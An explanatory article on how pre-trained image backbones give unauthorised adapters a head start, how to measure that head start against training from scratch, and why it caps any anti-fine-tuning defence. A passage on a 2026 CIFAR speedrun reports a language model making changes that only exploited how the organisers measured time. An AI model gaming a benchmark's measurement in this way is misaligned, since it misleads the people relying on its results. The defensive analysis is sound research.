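# How pre-trained backbones affect fine-tuning attacks and unauthorised model adaptation

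## What a pre-trained backbone is and what counts as unauthorised adaptation

In computer vision, a backbone is the main body of a neural network. It takes in an image and outputs a list of numbers, called features, that describe what is in the image. A much smaller part, the head, turns those features into an answer for one task, such as naming the animal in the picture. Developers usually take a backbone that somebody else has already trained on a large, general collection of images (pre-training), attach a head, and continue training with their own data (fine-tuning). This takes much less data and computing than training a new backbone for each task. Anyone who has the network's weights, the numbers set by training, can do the same, including people whose use the model's owner has forbidden or never licensed. Researchers have only partly worked out how much the backbone helps them and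 how much of that help an owner can take away.

### What pre-training leaves in the weights

*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) calls the combination of backbone and task-specific head the dominant way of building machine vision systems. Following *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025), a classifier can be written as f(x) = Ω(Φ(x)), where x is the image, Φ the backbone and Ω the head. For a task with ten classes, Ω can be a single layer that computes ten scores as weighted sums of the features. Papers differ on where the backbone ends and the head begins. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts everything before the final conversion of scores into probabilities as the backbone, so comparing results across papers requires checking which parts of the model each one froze or replaced.

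People who adapt a backbone want its features. In *DINOv3*, for example, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a family of backbones on images alone, without human labels. When they ran an aerial photograph through one of these networks and coloured each small patch by the main directions in which its features varied, roads, houses and greenery came out in different colours. Someone who wants a road detector therefore has to train only a small head, because the features already distinguish roads from their surroundings.

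The new task doesn't have to closely resemble the pre-training images either. Siméoni and colleagues compared a backbone pre-trained on ordinary web pictures with one of the same size pre-trained on satellite images. On six classification tasks with aerial and satellite pictures, the web version had a slightly higher mean score, 81.6 against 81.1. *Benchmarking DINOv3 for Multi-Task Stroke Analysis on Non-Contrast CT* (2025) left a backbone from the same family unchanged and trained only small heads on stroke patients' brain scans. This breadth makes backbones valuable, and it also makes it hard for an owner to foresee every use.

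### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

Training adjusts the weights a little at a time. A batch is the handful of examples that the network processes together, often a hundred or two. A step is one update of the weights after one batch. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. In the simplest version, a step is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

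where θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate and L for the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers on the batch were. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, so the step goes the other way.

Fine-tuning and training from scratch can both use this loop, on the same images and for the same number of steps, but they start from different values of θ. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights, while training from scratch starts from random numbers and has to learn the features as well as the head from the task's data. If all else is equal, any advantage of fine-tuning therefore comes from the backbone.

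Most of the experiments use a few public image datasets. The sizes below for ImageNet and the two CIFAR sets come from *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2021), and those for ImageNette, STL-10 and CelebA come from Deng and colleagues.

| Dataset | What it holds |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, for years the standard material for pre-training |
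| ImageNette | Ten fairly easy classes from ImageNet, with 12,894 training images |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 tiny colour pictures (32 × 32 pixels) in ten classes of animals and vehicles |
| CIFAR-100 | As many pictures of the same size, spread over 100 classes |
| STL-10 | Ten classes much like those of CIFAR-10, at 96 × 96 pixels, with only 5,000 labelled training images |
| Stanford Cars | About 16,000 photographs of cars in 196 classes, by make, model and year |
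| FGVC Aircraft | 10,000 photographs of aircraft in 100 classes, by model variant |
| CelebA | About 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces |

Researchers use harmless datasets such as CIFAR-10 as stand-ins for forbidden tasks and measure what happens. Hong and colleagues, for instance, pair CIFAR with STL and aim for a model that does well on one and badly on the other, although the two datasets have nearly the same classes.

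### The choices a fine-tuner makes

Someone adapting a backbone can either keep its last layer or re-initialise it, which means filling it with random numbers and training it again. Keeping the layer works only if it has the right number of outputs for the new task. Deng and colleagues pre-trained a classifier on ImageNette and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes, so the old layer could stay, even though an output that used to mean "parachute" now had to mean something like "frog". Someone adapting a ten-class model to the 196 classes of Stanford Cars would have to re-initialise the layer.

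The adapter also decides which layers to update. If they update all of them, the backbone can change to suit the new task. Updating only the last layer keeps the backbone frozen, which takes less compute and tests how useful the backbone's existing features are for the task. Researchers call this linear probing when the last layer is a new linear classifier.

Training only the last layer can give much lower accuracy than training the whole network. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned an undefended classifier on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs. Updating all layers gave 84.8 per cent accuracy with the old last layer and 85.1 per cent with a re-initialised one. Training only a re-initialised last layer gave 44.5 per cent, which is lower than they got from random weights with no backbone. MaungMaung and Kiya found a smaller gap when they moved an unprotected network from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. They got 72.85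 per cent with the backbone frozen and 90.60 per cent when they trained the whole network.

Frozen backbones can also perform well. Siméoni and colleagues reached state-of-the-art results in object detection without changing theirs, probably because it had been pre-trained on well over a billion images, while the one Deng and colleagues used had been pre-trained on fewer than 13,000. In any case, a defence tested only against last-layer training may have been tested only against the weakest adaptation method available.

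Deng and colleagues count 20 epochs as 5,000 steps, with a default batch size of 200 images. Each epoch is therefore 250 steps and 50,000 images, the size of the whole CIFAR-10 training set. Yet they also report giving the adapter only half of each restricted training set and keeping the other half for the defender. Perhaps each epoch runs through the adapter's half twice. The number of steps is therefore safer than the number of epochs for comparing this experiment with others.

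### Three ways to end up with someone else's backbone

Unauthorised adaptation is fine-tuning a model for a use that its owner has forbidden or not licensed. When someone does this by training from the model's weights, it is a fine-tuning attack. The restricted domain is the task or data on which the owner wants the attack to fail. Hong and colleagues mention both harmful and unauthorised domains. The owner wants nobody to succeed in a harmful domain. In an unauthorised domain, the task may be acceptable in itself, but the person adapting the model has no right to use it for that task. Running a stolen classifier on the job it was built for is also misuse, but it isn't adaptation.

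Whether an adaptation is authorised depends a good deal on how the person doing it obtained the weights. In the most common case, the weights are openly released under a licence that restricts their use. Under Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025), anyone who accepts the terms may modify the backbones and build on them, but agrees not to use them for activities subject to US arms-traffic regulations or for end uses that trade controls prohibit, including military, nuclear and espionage purposes. A contractor who fine-tunes such a backbone to detect artillery in drone footage, for an end use that those controls prohibit, breaks the agreement but still has a working detector. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) write in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* that open-weight licences offer legal protection "but no technical enforcement".

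There is some evidence that licence restrictions are lost as models are adapted and reused. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. The licence changed in about 15 per cent of some 320,000 links between a parent model and one derived from it, mostly from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive or share-alike ones. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed models into finished software and found that 35.5 per cent of those transitions dropped restrictive clauses. People downstream may therefore never see a prohibition, although a wrong licence label doesn't prove that anyone used the model in a forbidden way.

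The best-documented harm comes from image generators. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants of open image models made to depict identifiable people, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. Of about 2,000 such variants examined more closely, 96 per cent targeted women. Most of the makers had used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This can take as little as 20 photographs, one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes. It is unclear whether all of these variants were unauthorised. Hugging Face bars content published without the consent of the people shown, whereas Civitai, which hosted most of the variants, bans suggestive depictions of real people but does not plainly ban the models themselves.

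A second kind of adapter has the weights but lacks a key that makes them useful. MaungMaung and Kiya built image classifiers of this sort by scrambling every training picture, block by block, according to a secret key. A rightful user scrambles new pictures in the same way before giving them to the network. In one version, trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93.41 per cent with the right key and averaged 12.67 per cent over a thousand wrong ones, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing and 95.45 per cent for the unprotected network. Low accuracy without the key may not matter to an adapter who plans to train the network on their own pictures, as long as the locked weights are a better starting point than random numbers. An owner can also encrypt some of the weights, which the adapter must then replace before training.

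In the third situation, the owner never meant to share the model. For example, a firm might sell parking cameras with a car classifier stored inside. A competitor buys one, copies the network, and fine-tunes the copy to tell aircraft apart for an airport product. The competitor breaches no licence, because the firm gave none. The firm might have hidden a watermark in the weights to prove ownership later, but the model works just as well with a watermark, and MaungMaung and Kiya point out that a thief can keep using a watermarked model without arousing suspicion.

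### The adapter's fallback

All three adapters need images for their task, and anyone who has those images can train a model without the backbone. Deng and colleagues therefore treat training from scratch as the adversary's worst case, because an adversary who gets a worse result from fine-tuning a defended model can discard it and train from scratch instead. They count any result better than training from scratch but worse than fine-tuning the undefended model as a partial success for the adversary.

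An owner can hope to remove only the advantage that a backbone gives, because an adapter who cannot profit from it can still train from scratch. Once a defended backbone is no better than random weights, making it worse gains the owner nothing, however far accuracy falls. How much protection this offers varies from case to case. A small CIFAR-10 classifier takes little compute to train from scratch, whereas the largest DINOv3 model took Siméoni and colleagues 61,440 GPU-hours, or about seven years on a single GPU. Even then, an adapter who can pay for the compute could train an equivalent backbone. Sakamoto and colleagues, writing about language models, accept that no defence can stop an attacker with enough computing power to do this.

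## Setting the attacker's budget and measuring the head start

An adapter can train a model from scratch, so a backbone helps them only as far as it improves on that option. This improvement is the head start. To measure it, an assessor trains on the same task from the pre-trained weights and from random ones, then compares the results at equal budgets. It is hard to decide what counts towards the budget and to train the from-scratch model as well as a determined adapter would.

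### The procedure

The assessor first defines the restricted task precisely enough to test it. "Military use" is too vague to train a network on, so the assessor might instead specify detecting artillery in drone photographs, with a chosen set of images, labels and a scoring method. It also helps to decide what score would make the adapted model useful to the attacker, because a detector that finds only one gun in ten may be worthless.

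Next, the assessor fixes the adapter's number of labelled images and compute budget. Both training runs get the same images. The natural unit for compute is the GPU-hour, one graphics processor running for one hour. Steps or epochs also work if both runs use the same network and batch size and update the same layers, because each step then takes the same amount of compute. They aren't comparable if one run freezes the backbone or uses a smaller network.

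The assessor then trains both ways under that budget, and preferably under several smaller ones, repeating each run with different random seeds. Plotting accuracy against budget gives one curve for each way of training. The assessor should choose settings such as the learning rate through trials on images held back from the adapter's own collection, and keep the test images for the final score.

Each budget needs its own run that finishes its learning-rate schedule on time, because reading both curves off a single pair of long runs can mislead. Most training recipes lower the learning rate towards the end, and accuracy often jumps when they do. Ten epochs into a 20-epoch run, the rate may still be high, so the accuracy there understates what a run planned for ten epochs would reach. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports a related problem in language models.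 It compares eleven optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, and finds that their ranking often changed during training.

### Accuracy gap and speed-up

Let A_ft(B) be the best accuracy that fine-tuning reaches at a total cost of at most B, and A_scratch(B) the best that training from scratch reaches at the same cost. The first measure of the head start is the accuracy gap at budget B, in percentage points:

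G(B) = A_ft(B) − A_scratch(B)

For the second measure, let C_ft(p) and C_scratch(p) be the lowest costs at which each method reaches accuracy p. The speed-up at p is

S(p) = C_scratch(p) / C_ft(p)

The gap suits an owner who has a fair idea of the likely adapter's budget. An owner who knows what accuracy would be dangerous can use the speed-up to measure how much the backbone reduces the budget needed to reach it. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) uses the same ratio to compare training methods, and notes that its value depends on the resource, the target and how well tuned the baseline is.

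Sometimes training from scratch never reaches p with the images available. C_scratch(p) is then effectively infinite, and the assessor can report only that the speed-up exceeds the largest from-scratch budget tried divided by C_ft(p).

### A worked example

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned their undefended ImageNette classifier on CIFAR-10 and also trained the same architecture, a CAFormer with 53.9 million weights, on CIFAR-10 from scratch. The table gives their mean accuracies over five runs and the gap calculated from those means. The fine-tuning column is for the version that kept the old last layer and updated all layers.

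| Epochs | Steps | From scratch (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 49.1 | 42.8 | −6.3 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 59.5 | 78.5 | 19.0 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 60.6 | 82.4 | 21.8 |
| 15 | 3,750 | 62.0 | 84.2 | 22.2 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 62.7 | 84.8 | 22.1 |

Training from scratch leads after one epoch, but fine-tuning is 22.1 points ahead after 20. An assessor who looked only at the shortest budget would conclude that the backbone was a handicap.

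The speed-up varies just as much with the target. Training from scratch took 20 epochs to reach 62.7 per cent, and fine-tuning passed that level between epoch 1 and epoch 5, so the speed-up is between 4 and 20 times. For a target of 49.1 per cent it is at most 1, because training from scratch got there in one epoch and fine-tuning needed longer. The speed-up cannot be calculated for 84.8 per cent, because training from scratch never came close to that level.

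A straight line between the two fine-tuning results would put the point where accuracy reaches the target at just over three epochs and the speed-up at about 6, but this is only a reasonable guess. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, estimated the speed-up from one training trick at 27 per cent by fitting a curve to the results, and noted that straight-line interpolation would have given 52 per cent. Recording accuracy at every epoch around the target is better than interpolating.

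The early lead of training from scratch is also less certain than it looks. In what seem to be repeats of the same experiment, Deng and colleagues report 52.4 and 52.9 per cent for fine-tuning after one epoch, which puts it ahead of training from scratch. When they replaced their default optimiser, Momentum, with Adam, another common one, fine-tuning reached 87.4 per cent after one epoch and training from scratch reached 53.7. Fine-tuning probably lagged at epoch 1 because its settings were slow, and anyone adapting the model would have found faster ones by trying Adam.

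It is unclear whether this adapter had the full CIFAR-10 training set or only half of it, seen twice per epoch. The experiment with other batch sizes doesn't settle this. Its 20 epochs took 20,000 steps at a batch size of 50 and 4,000 steps at 250, which is again 50,000 images per epoch in both cases. The comparison within the table is still valid, assuming both methods had the same images. Comparing the table with results from other papers is riskier, because adapting a model with 25,000 distinct images is harder than with 50,000.

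### What the adapter pays for

Fine-tuning looks cheap partly because someone else has paid for the pre-training. Whether to include that cost depends on who is making the estimate, and an older experiment shows how much this choice matters.

*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) compares object detectors that started from an ImageNet backbone with detectors that started from random weights. Both kinds were trained on COCO, a collection of about 118,000 photographs of everyday scenes, and scored by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects and drawing tight boxes around them. After about 24 epochs of training, a usual length for fine-tuning at the time, the pre-trained detector reached 40.3 AP and the random one 36.8, a gap of 3.5 points. With longer training the gap shrank to 1.3, 0.3 and then 0.2 points, and after about 72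 epochs the random detector was slightly ahead, with 41.3 AP to the pre-trained detector's 41.1.

He and colleagues argued that it was fairer to compare 72 epochs of training from scratch with 24 epochs of fine-tuning, because the pre-trained detector had already been trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs. Their image sizes and epoch counts imply roughly 9.5 trillion pixels processed for pre-training plus fine-tuning, and 9.1 trillion for training from scratch. Including pre-training in the total is the right way to count for a laboratory deciding whether to pre-train at all.

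An adapter who downloads the weights only has to run the fine-tuning, which processes about 3 trillion of those pixels. He et al. list not having to repeat pre-training among the advantages of ImageNet models. For unauthorised adaptation, C_ft(p) should therefore exclude pre-training compute. For example, a contractor who fine-tunes DINOv3 doesn't have to repeat the GPU-hours Meta spent training it. If the adapter stole the weights, an assessor should record the resources used in the theft separately, because they aren't measured in GPU-hours.

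The search for good settings should count towards the adapter's budget. Sakamoto and colleagues explicitly include failed trials in their definition of adaptation cost when reaching the target takes a search over batch size, sequence length or learning rate. An adapter who tries five learning rates for 20 epochs each has used 100 epochs, even if they report only the last 20 in a paper or forum post.

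Leaving the search for working settings out of the attacker's budget would matter most for defended models. Suppose a defence leaves only one learning rate in ten that works. An evaluation at that rate alone would show no effect from the defence, even though a real attacker may need ten runs to find it. A defender can also make the opposite mistake by trying one or two standard settings, seeing them fail, and reporting that fine-tuning fails.

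Once somebody publishes a recipe, though, the next adapter with the same model and task only has to pay for one run, not the search. Sakamoto and colleagues similarly point out that one attacker may recover an unlocked version of the model and share it with the others, so that the group bears the cost of recovery only once. An owner who expects a community of adapters should therefore divide the cost of search and recovery by the number of people likely to benefit.

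### A fair from-scratch reference

The from-scratch run needs as much care as the fine-tuning run but tends to get less. Researchers usually take a well-tested fine-tuning recipe, apply it unchanged to randomly initialised weights, and record the result.

The two starting points need different settings. Pre-trained weights are already near something useful, and a large step can throw them away. Random weights have further to travel. Deng and colleagues tried five learning rates on both, with these results after 20 epochs:

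| Learning rate | From scratch (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 39.7 | 63.0 | 23.3 |
| 0.00001 | 43.5 | 74.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.0001 | 54.9 | 84.8 | 29.9 |
| 0.001 | 58.7 | 87.2 | 28.5 |
| 0.01 | 62.8 | 41.9 | −20.9 |
| Best rate for each | 62.8 | 87.2 | 24.4 |

If the pre-trained and from-scratch models share one learning rate, pre-training can appear to give a head start of 30 points or a handicap of 21, depending on the rate chosen. With the best rate for each, the gap is 24.4 points. Deng and colleagues seem to have avoided this problem in their main experiment, since their from-scratch result of 62.7 per cent matches the result for a rate of 0.01, not their stated default of 0.0001. But 0.01 was the highest rate they tried, and from-scratch accuracy was still rising at that rate. When the best setting is at the edge of the range tested, the search should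 go further.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step to discourage overfitting, needs its own search, and so does the schedule for lowering the learning rate. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* traces many of the speed-ups claimed for new optimisers to poorly tuned baselines. After fair searches most of the advantage disappeared, and at the largest model size tested, 1.2 billion weights, the best alternative was only 1.1 times as fast as the standard optimiser. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) recommends giving each method a comparable tuning budget, and warns that reusing one method's settings for another can be unfair in either direction. Both works concern language models, but the speed-up measured for a pre-trained backbone can also be inflated by a poorly tuned baseline. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer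 Better?*, optimised the settings for both fine-tuning and training from scratch, and still found fine-tuning 17 times as fast on average.

A fair comparison between pre-trained and random starting weights sometimes requires changing the network itself. Many image networks contain batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features using averages over the current batch. Object detectors work on large images, so few fit into a batch and the averages are poor. A fine-tuner can freeze the averages from pre-training instead, but someone starting from random weights has none to freeze. So He and colleagues used kinds of normalisation that work with small batches per processor for both starting points. Without that change, training from scratch would have looked harder than it is.

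An adapter who trains from scratch can also use a different architecture from the owner's, which makes a large difference in the experiments by Deng and colleagues. After 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 from random weights, their five architectures ranged from 61.5 per cent (ResNet-50) to 78.8 per cent (VGG, an older and simpler design). Fine-tuning beat training the same architecture from scratch by 22.2 points for CAFormer and 5.8 for VGG, but trailed it by 0.6 for ResNet-18. However, an adapter who trained from scratch instead of using the CAFormer backbone would pick VGG, and the fine-tuned CAFormer's lead over that VGG is about 6 points. This lead is closer to what the backbone does for an adapter than the 22-point gap, which measures what pre-training did for CAFormer.

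### How fast training from scratch has become

Even 78.8 per cent is far below the accuracy achievable on CIFAR-10. Jordan aimed to reach 94 per cent, roughly human accuracy, as fast as possible on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The starting point was a small network with 1.97 million weights and an ordinary training recipe. With carefully chosen learning rate, momentum and weight decay, it reached 94 per cent in 45 epochs, which took 18.3 seconds.

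Jordan then added improvements one at a time. The most effective was to compute the first layer's filters directly from the statistics of small image patches and leave them fixed, which cut training to 21 epochs and 8.0 seconds. Better starting values for the other layers, changes to the optimiser and a more even way of mirroring images cut training further, to 9.9 epochs. With the code compiled for the processor, a run took 3.29 seconds. The 94 per cent figure depends on averaging predictions over shifted and mirrored copies of each picture at test time. Without this averaging, the mean was 93.2 per cent.

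The record has since fallen further. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026), from the research group Fulcrum, describes asking language models to speed up the fastest public recipe, which took 1.98 seconds. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut this to 1.828 seconds, mainly by training on shrunken images first and full-size ones later. That figure excludes changes that only exploited how Fulcrum measured time. The search took far more computation than the roughly two seconds of training needed by anyone who copies the finished recipe. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens of model text, and one still had more than 25 GPU-hours of its testing budget left after using half its tokens.

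Suppose an adapter can fine-tune a backbone to 94 per cent in one second. That is 18 times as fast as Jordan's ordinary recipe, but only 1.8 times as fast as the 2026 record. The backbone is the same in both comparisons, so an assessor who made only the first would overstate the head start tenfold. Jordan's first recipe was already well tuned, and a poorly tuned reference could inflate the estimate much more.

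These results also suggest that, in the worked example, an adapter with the full CIFAR-10 training set would do better to train from random weights than to fine-tune the pre-trained CAFormer. Deng and colleagues' fine-tuned CAFormer reached 84.8 per cent after processing a million images, counting repeats, while Jordan's network reached 94 per cent from random weights after about half as many. Fine-tuning with Adam took the CAFormer to about 90 per cent, which closes only part of the gap. The conclusion is less certain for an adapter with 25,000 images, because Jordan used all 50,000. A backbone pre-trained on far more pictures than ImageNette holds could well make fine-tuning the better choice again.

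A measured head start therefore depends on the training methods available at the time. In 2011 the best published accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80.5 per cent, and by Jordan's count that method needed 26 times as much computation as the current method that reaches 94 per cent. Fine-tuning methods also improve, so the head start does not necessarily shrink every year. But an owner who still uses the figure measured at release three years later is relying on old training recipes.

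### The locking factor

The same ratio can describe a defence. Write f for the original model and g for the defended one. Sakamoto and colleagues define the adaptation cost of g for a task as the cost of the cheapest strategy that reaches performance p:

C(g → p) = min C(𝒜), over all strategies 𝒜 that bring g to at least p

The strategies include fine-tuning the whole model, rebuilding parts of it, undoing the defence by algebra where that is possible, and any combination of these. A defence has locking factor κ, greater than 1, if

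C(g → p) ≥ κ · C(f → p)

for every downstream task and every target p, with costs in GPU-hours. A locking factor of 10 means that the cheapest way to adapt the defended model costs at least ten times as much as the cheapest way to adapt the original. The definition has a second condition, because an owner could otherwise lock a model by ruining it. On every task, the defended model's loss must stay within a small tolerance ε of the original's.

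The definition comes with assumptions about the attacker, who has the published weights and knows exactly how the defence works. They lack only the private information that the owner used in applying it. Their compute budget lies far below the cost of pre-training an equivalent model and far below the cost of distilling one:

C_attack ≪ min{C_pretrain, C_distill}

Distilling means training a fresh, undefended model to reproduce the outputs of the defended one. It requires only the ability to run the defended model, which the owner has to allow for the model to be useful. Sakamoto and colleagues put the two costs at the same order of magnitude. The assumption rules out starting again for most attackers of the large language models they have in mind, but it may not do so for anyone attacking a small image classifier.

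### The ceiling on any defence

When training from scratch is affordable, it limits what the best possible defence can do. Take an adapter who wants accuracy p and holds a defended model. Let C_def(p) be the cost of fine-tuning that model to p, search included. The adapter can pay this, or train from scratch for C_scratch(p), or distil an undefended copy and fine-tune that for C_distill + C_ft(p). A sensible adapter takes the cheapest:

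cost with the defence = min{C_def(p), C_scratch(p), C_distill + C_ft(p)}

Without the defence, the adapter would have paid C_ft(p). Dividing by that amount gives the factor by which the defence multiplies the adapter's cost. However large C_def(p) becomes, the minimum can't exceed C_scratch(p), so

cost multiplier ≤ C_scratch(p) / C_ft(p) = S(p)

The right-hand side is the original speed-up, so no defence can increase the resources an adapter needs by a larger factor than the backbone reduced them. Distillation adds a second limit, 1 + C_distill/C_ft(p), which matters when the adapter can't feasibly train from scratch but can copy the model.

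Suppose fine-tuning the original model takes 2 GPU-hours, training from scratch takes 30 and distilling takes 5,000. The owner then applies a defence that increases fine-tuning to 200 GPU-hours. A test that only compares fine-tuning before and after the defence shows a hundredfold increase, but the attacker can train from scratch instead, so the compute needed has risen only 15-fold. Strengthening the defence would not raise it further, because training from scratch would still take 30 GPU-hours.

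The accuracy gap similarly limits what a defence can achieve. At budget B, the adapter can always reach A_scratch(B) by training from scratch, so a defence can lower the adapter's accuracy by at most G(B) points. In the example with CAFormer and CIFAR-10, that limit is 22.1 points after 20 epochs, even if the defended network never does better than random guessing. Measured against a VGG trained from scratch, the limit is about 6 points.

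Sakamoto and colleagues require their factor to hold for every task and every target, which is reasonable when the adapter cannot train from scratch. If the adapter can, a single number for a whole model is hard to defend, because the ceiling changes with p. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the ceiling is at most 1 for a target of 49.1 per cent, so there is nothing to lock, and between 4 and 20 for 62.7 per cent. CAFormer trained from scratch never reaches 78.8 per cent, so it gives no ceiling for that target. VGG trained from scratch reaches it in 20 epochs and the fine-tuned CAFormer in between 5 and 10, so the ratio of epochs puts the ceiling between 2 and 4. A locking factor claimed for an image model should therefore be reported with its task, target accuracy and from-scratch reference.

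The ceiling is highest when the adapter has few images. He and colleagues repeated their detection experiment on smaller subsets of COCO. With 10,000 photographs, training from scratch still caught up with fine-tuning (25.9 AP against 26.0), though it took 220,000 steps instead of 60,000. With 3,500 photographs, training from scratch reached only 9.3 AP, against 16.0 for fine-tuning. With 1,000, it reached 3.5 against 9.9, and a separate search for better settings raised its score only to 5.4. More computing would not have helped, because the network had already learned its few training pictures and was failing on new ones. For an adapter with so few images, C_scratch(p) is effectively infinite, so the ceiling depends on the cost of collecting and labelling several thousand more photographs, distilling the defended model, or finding another backbone.

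## How large the head start is on image benchmarks, and why it varies

A defence can increase the training an adapter needs by at most the factor that the backbone saved, so an owner needs a realistic figure for that saving. For image classification, the most careful measurement is probably still Kornblith and colleagues' from 2018. They found fine-tuning about 17 times as fast as training from scratch, but they tested only one network. Later results range from a saving of under a third to tasks on which training from scratch never catches up with fine-tuning.

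### Sixteen networks on twelve datasets

Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters over it, on 12 classification datasets with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. The datasets include the CIFAR sets and others that cover scenes, textures, and fine distinctions between dishes, birds, pets, flowers, cars and aircraft. For each network and dataset, they trained a linear classifier on frozen features from a version pre-trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned the whole pre-trained network, and trained the same architecture from random weights.

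Fine-tuning and training from scratch each ran for 20,000 steps of 256 images, and each had its own search over seven learning rates, combined with seven strengths of weight decay or none. The search for training from scratch used learning rates ten times as high and stronger weight decay, because training from scratch worked best in that range. Poorly chosen settings are therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference between the two.

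Fine-tuning gave higher accuracy than training from scratch in 189 of the 192 combinations. It also beat the linear classifier on frozen features in 179 of them.

To compare speeds across datasets, Kornblith's team needed a target that means roughly the same on an easy task as on a hard one. Plain accuracy doesn't work well for this. Going from 50 to 51 per cent removes one error in fifty, while going from 98 to 99 per cent removes half of them. They used the odds of a correct answer instead:

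odds = p / (1 − p)

where p is the accuracy. A network with 90 per cent accuracy gets nine answers right for each one wrong, so its odds are 9. At 99 per cent the odds are 99. The target was 90 per cent of the best odds reached with any length of training. If the best accuracy is 90 per cent, the target is odds of 8.1, or 89.0 per cent accuracy. If the best is 99 per cent, the target is 98.9 per cent. In other words, they timed how long training took to get close to its final level.

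Across the datasets, fine-tuning took a geometric mean of 1,151 steps (26 epochs) and training from scratch took 19,531 (444 epochs), which gives the 17-fold speed-up. The middle half of the datasets took 267 to 4,882 steps to fine-tune and 9,765 to 39,062 to train from scratch. The speed-up on any one task could easily be 5-fold or 50-fold.

These timings come from only one of the 16 networks, Inception v4, which has 41 million weights. The 17-fold figure also differs slightly from the speed-up S(p), which compares how much training each method needs to reach the same accuracy. Each method's target was probably 90 per cent of its own best odds, since training from scratch would otherwise never have reached the target on datasets where it stayed well behind. On those datasets, the fine-tuned network passes the lower from-scratch target before it reaches its own, so the average speed-up at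 equal accuracy would be somewhat larger than 17.

### When only the speed advantage remains

On two datasets, the backbone made training much faster but barely more accurate. Inception v4 reached 93.3 per cent accuracy on Stanford Cars with fine-tuning and 92.7 per cent from scratch. On FGVC Aircraft, the scores were 89.0 and 88.8 per cent. Fine-tuning reached these levels in about a tenth of the steps, so an owner who compared only the final accuracies would miss how much training the backbone saves someone building a car classifier.

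Kornblith and colleagues think ImageNet's labels explain the small gain in accuracy. ImageNet contains more training pictures of cars than Stanford Cars does (12,455 against 8,144), but it has only ten broad classes for them, such as sports cars. A network can learn those classes without learning to tell one model year from the next. By contrast, most of the cat and dog breeds in the pet dataset are already ImageNet classes.

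With less data, fine-tuning regains its lead in accuracy, but on FGVC Aircraft, training from scratch matched it with only 1,600 images, or 16 per class. Matching it took a lot of computation. The from-scratch runs on these small subsets lasted at least 78,125 steps of 16 images, so they processed at least 1.25 million images, counting repeats, whereas a hundred epochs of fine-tuning on 1,600 images would process 160,000. Kornblith's team also chose the settings using a large validation set, which someone adapting a model with only 1,600 labelled images wouldn't have. Other tasks can also require more data. The object detectors that He and colleagues trained from scratch were still much less accurate than fine-tuned ones with 3,500 images.

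At the other extreme, an adapter may have more data than the people who trained the backbone. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, 2017) trained two copies of a convolutional network on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million web images with automatically produced labels. One copy started from ImageNet weights and the other from random weights. The ImageNet copy was ahead for the first 15 million iterations, and the two were then level until the runs stopped at 36 million.

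Those 15 million iterations covered about 480 million images. The whole run took about two months on 50 GPUs, so at a steady pace the head start lasted about 25 days, or 30,000 GPU-hours on the hardware of the time. Few adapters have the budget to train for that long. The crossing point is uncertain, because both copies used the same learning-rate schedule and stopped well short of the planned 90 million iterations.

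The gain in accuracy lasted when Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their JFT backbone on ImageNet, reaching 79.2 per cent against 77.5 per cent from random weights. A backbone seems to help final accuracy most when its pre-training data adds a lot to the data that the person adapting the model already has.

### Measurements with newer backbones

Many current backbones are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. They usually need more training data than convolutional networks because less of their design is specific to images. Developers also pre-train them on datasets far larger than ImageNet, so we would expect the head start to have grown.

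Newer backbones have probably increased the head start on Stanford Cars. Siméoni and colleagues froze the largest DINOv3 model, which has about 7 billion weights, and trained only a linear layer on its features. This gave 95.0 per cent on Cars and 88.2 per cent on Aircraft. The Cars result beats both the Inception v4 that Kornblith's team trained from scratch (92.7 per cent) and the one they fine-tuned. The Aircraft result is close to that of their from-scratch model (88.8 per cent). The comparison isn't controlled, since the networks differ enormously in size and a current from-scratch recipe might do better than one from 2018. Still, the tiny gain from pre-training on Cars in 2018 seems at least partly due to the limits of ImageNet backbones.

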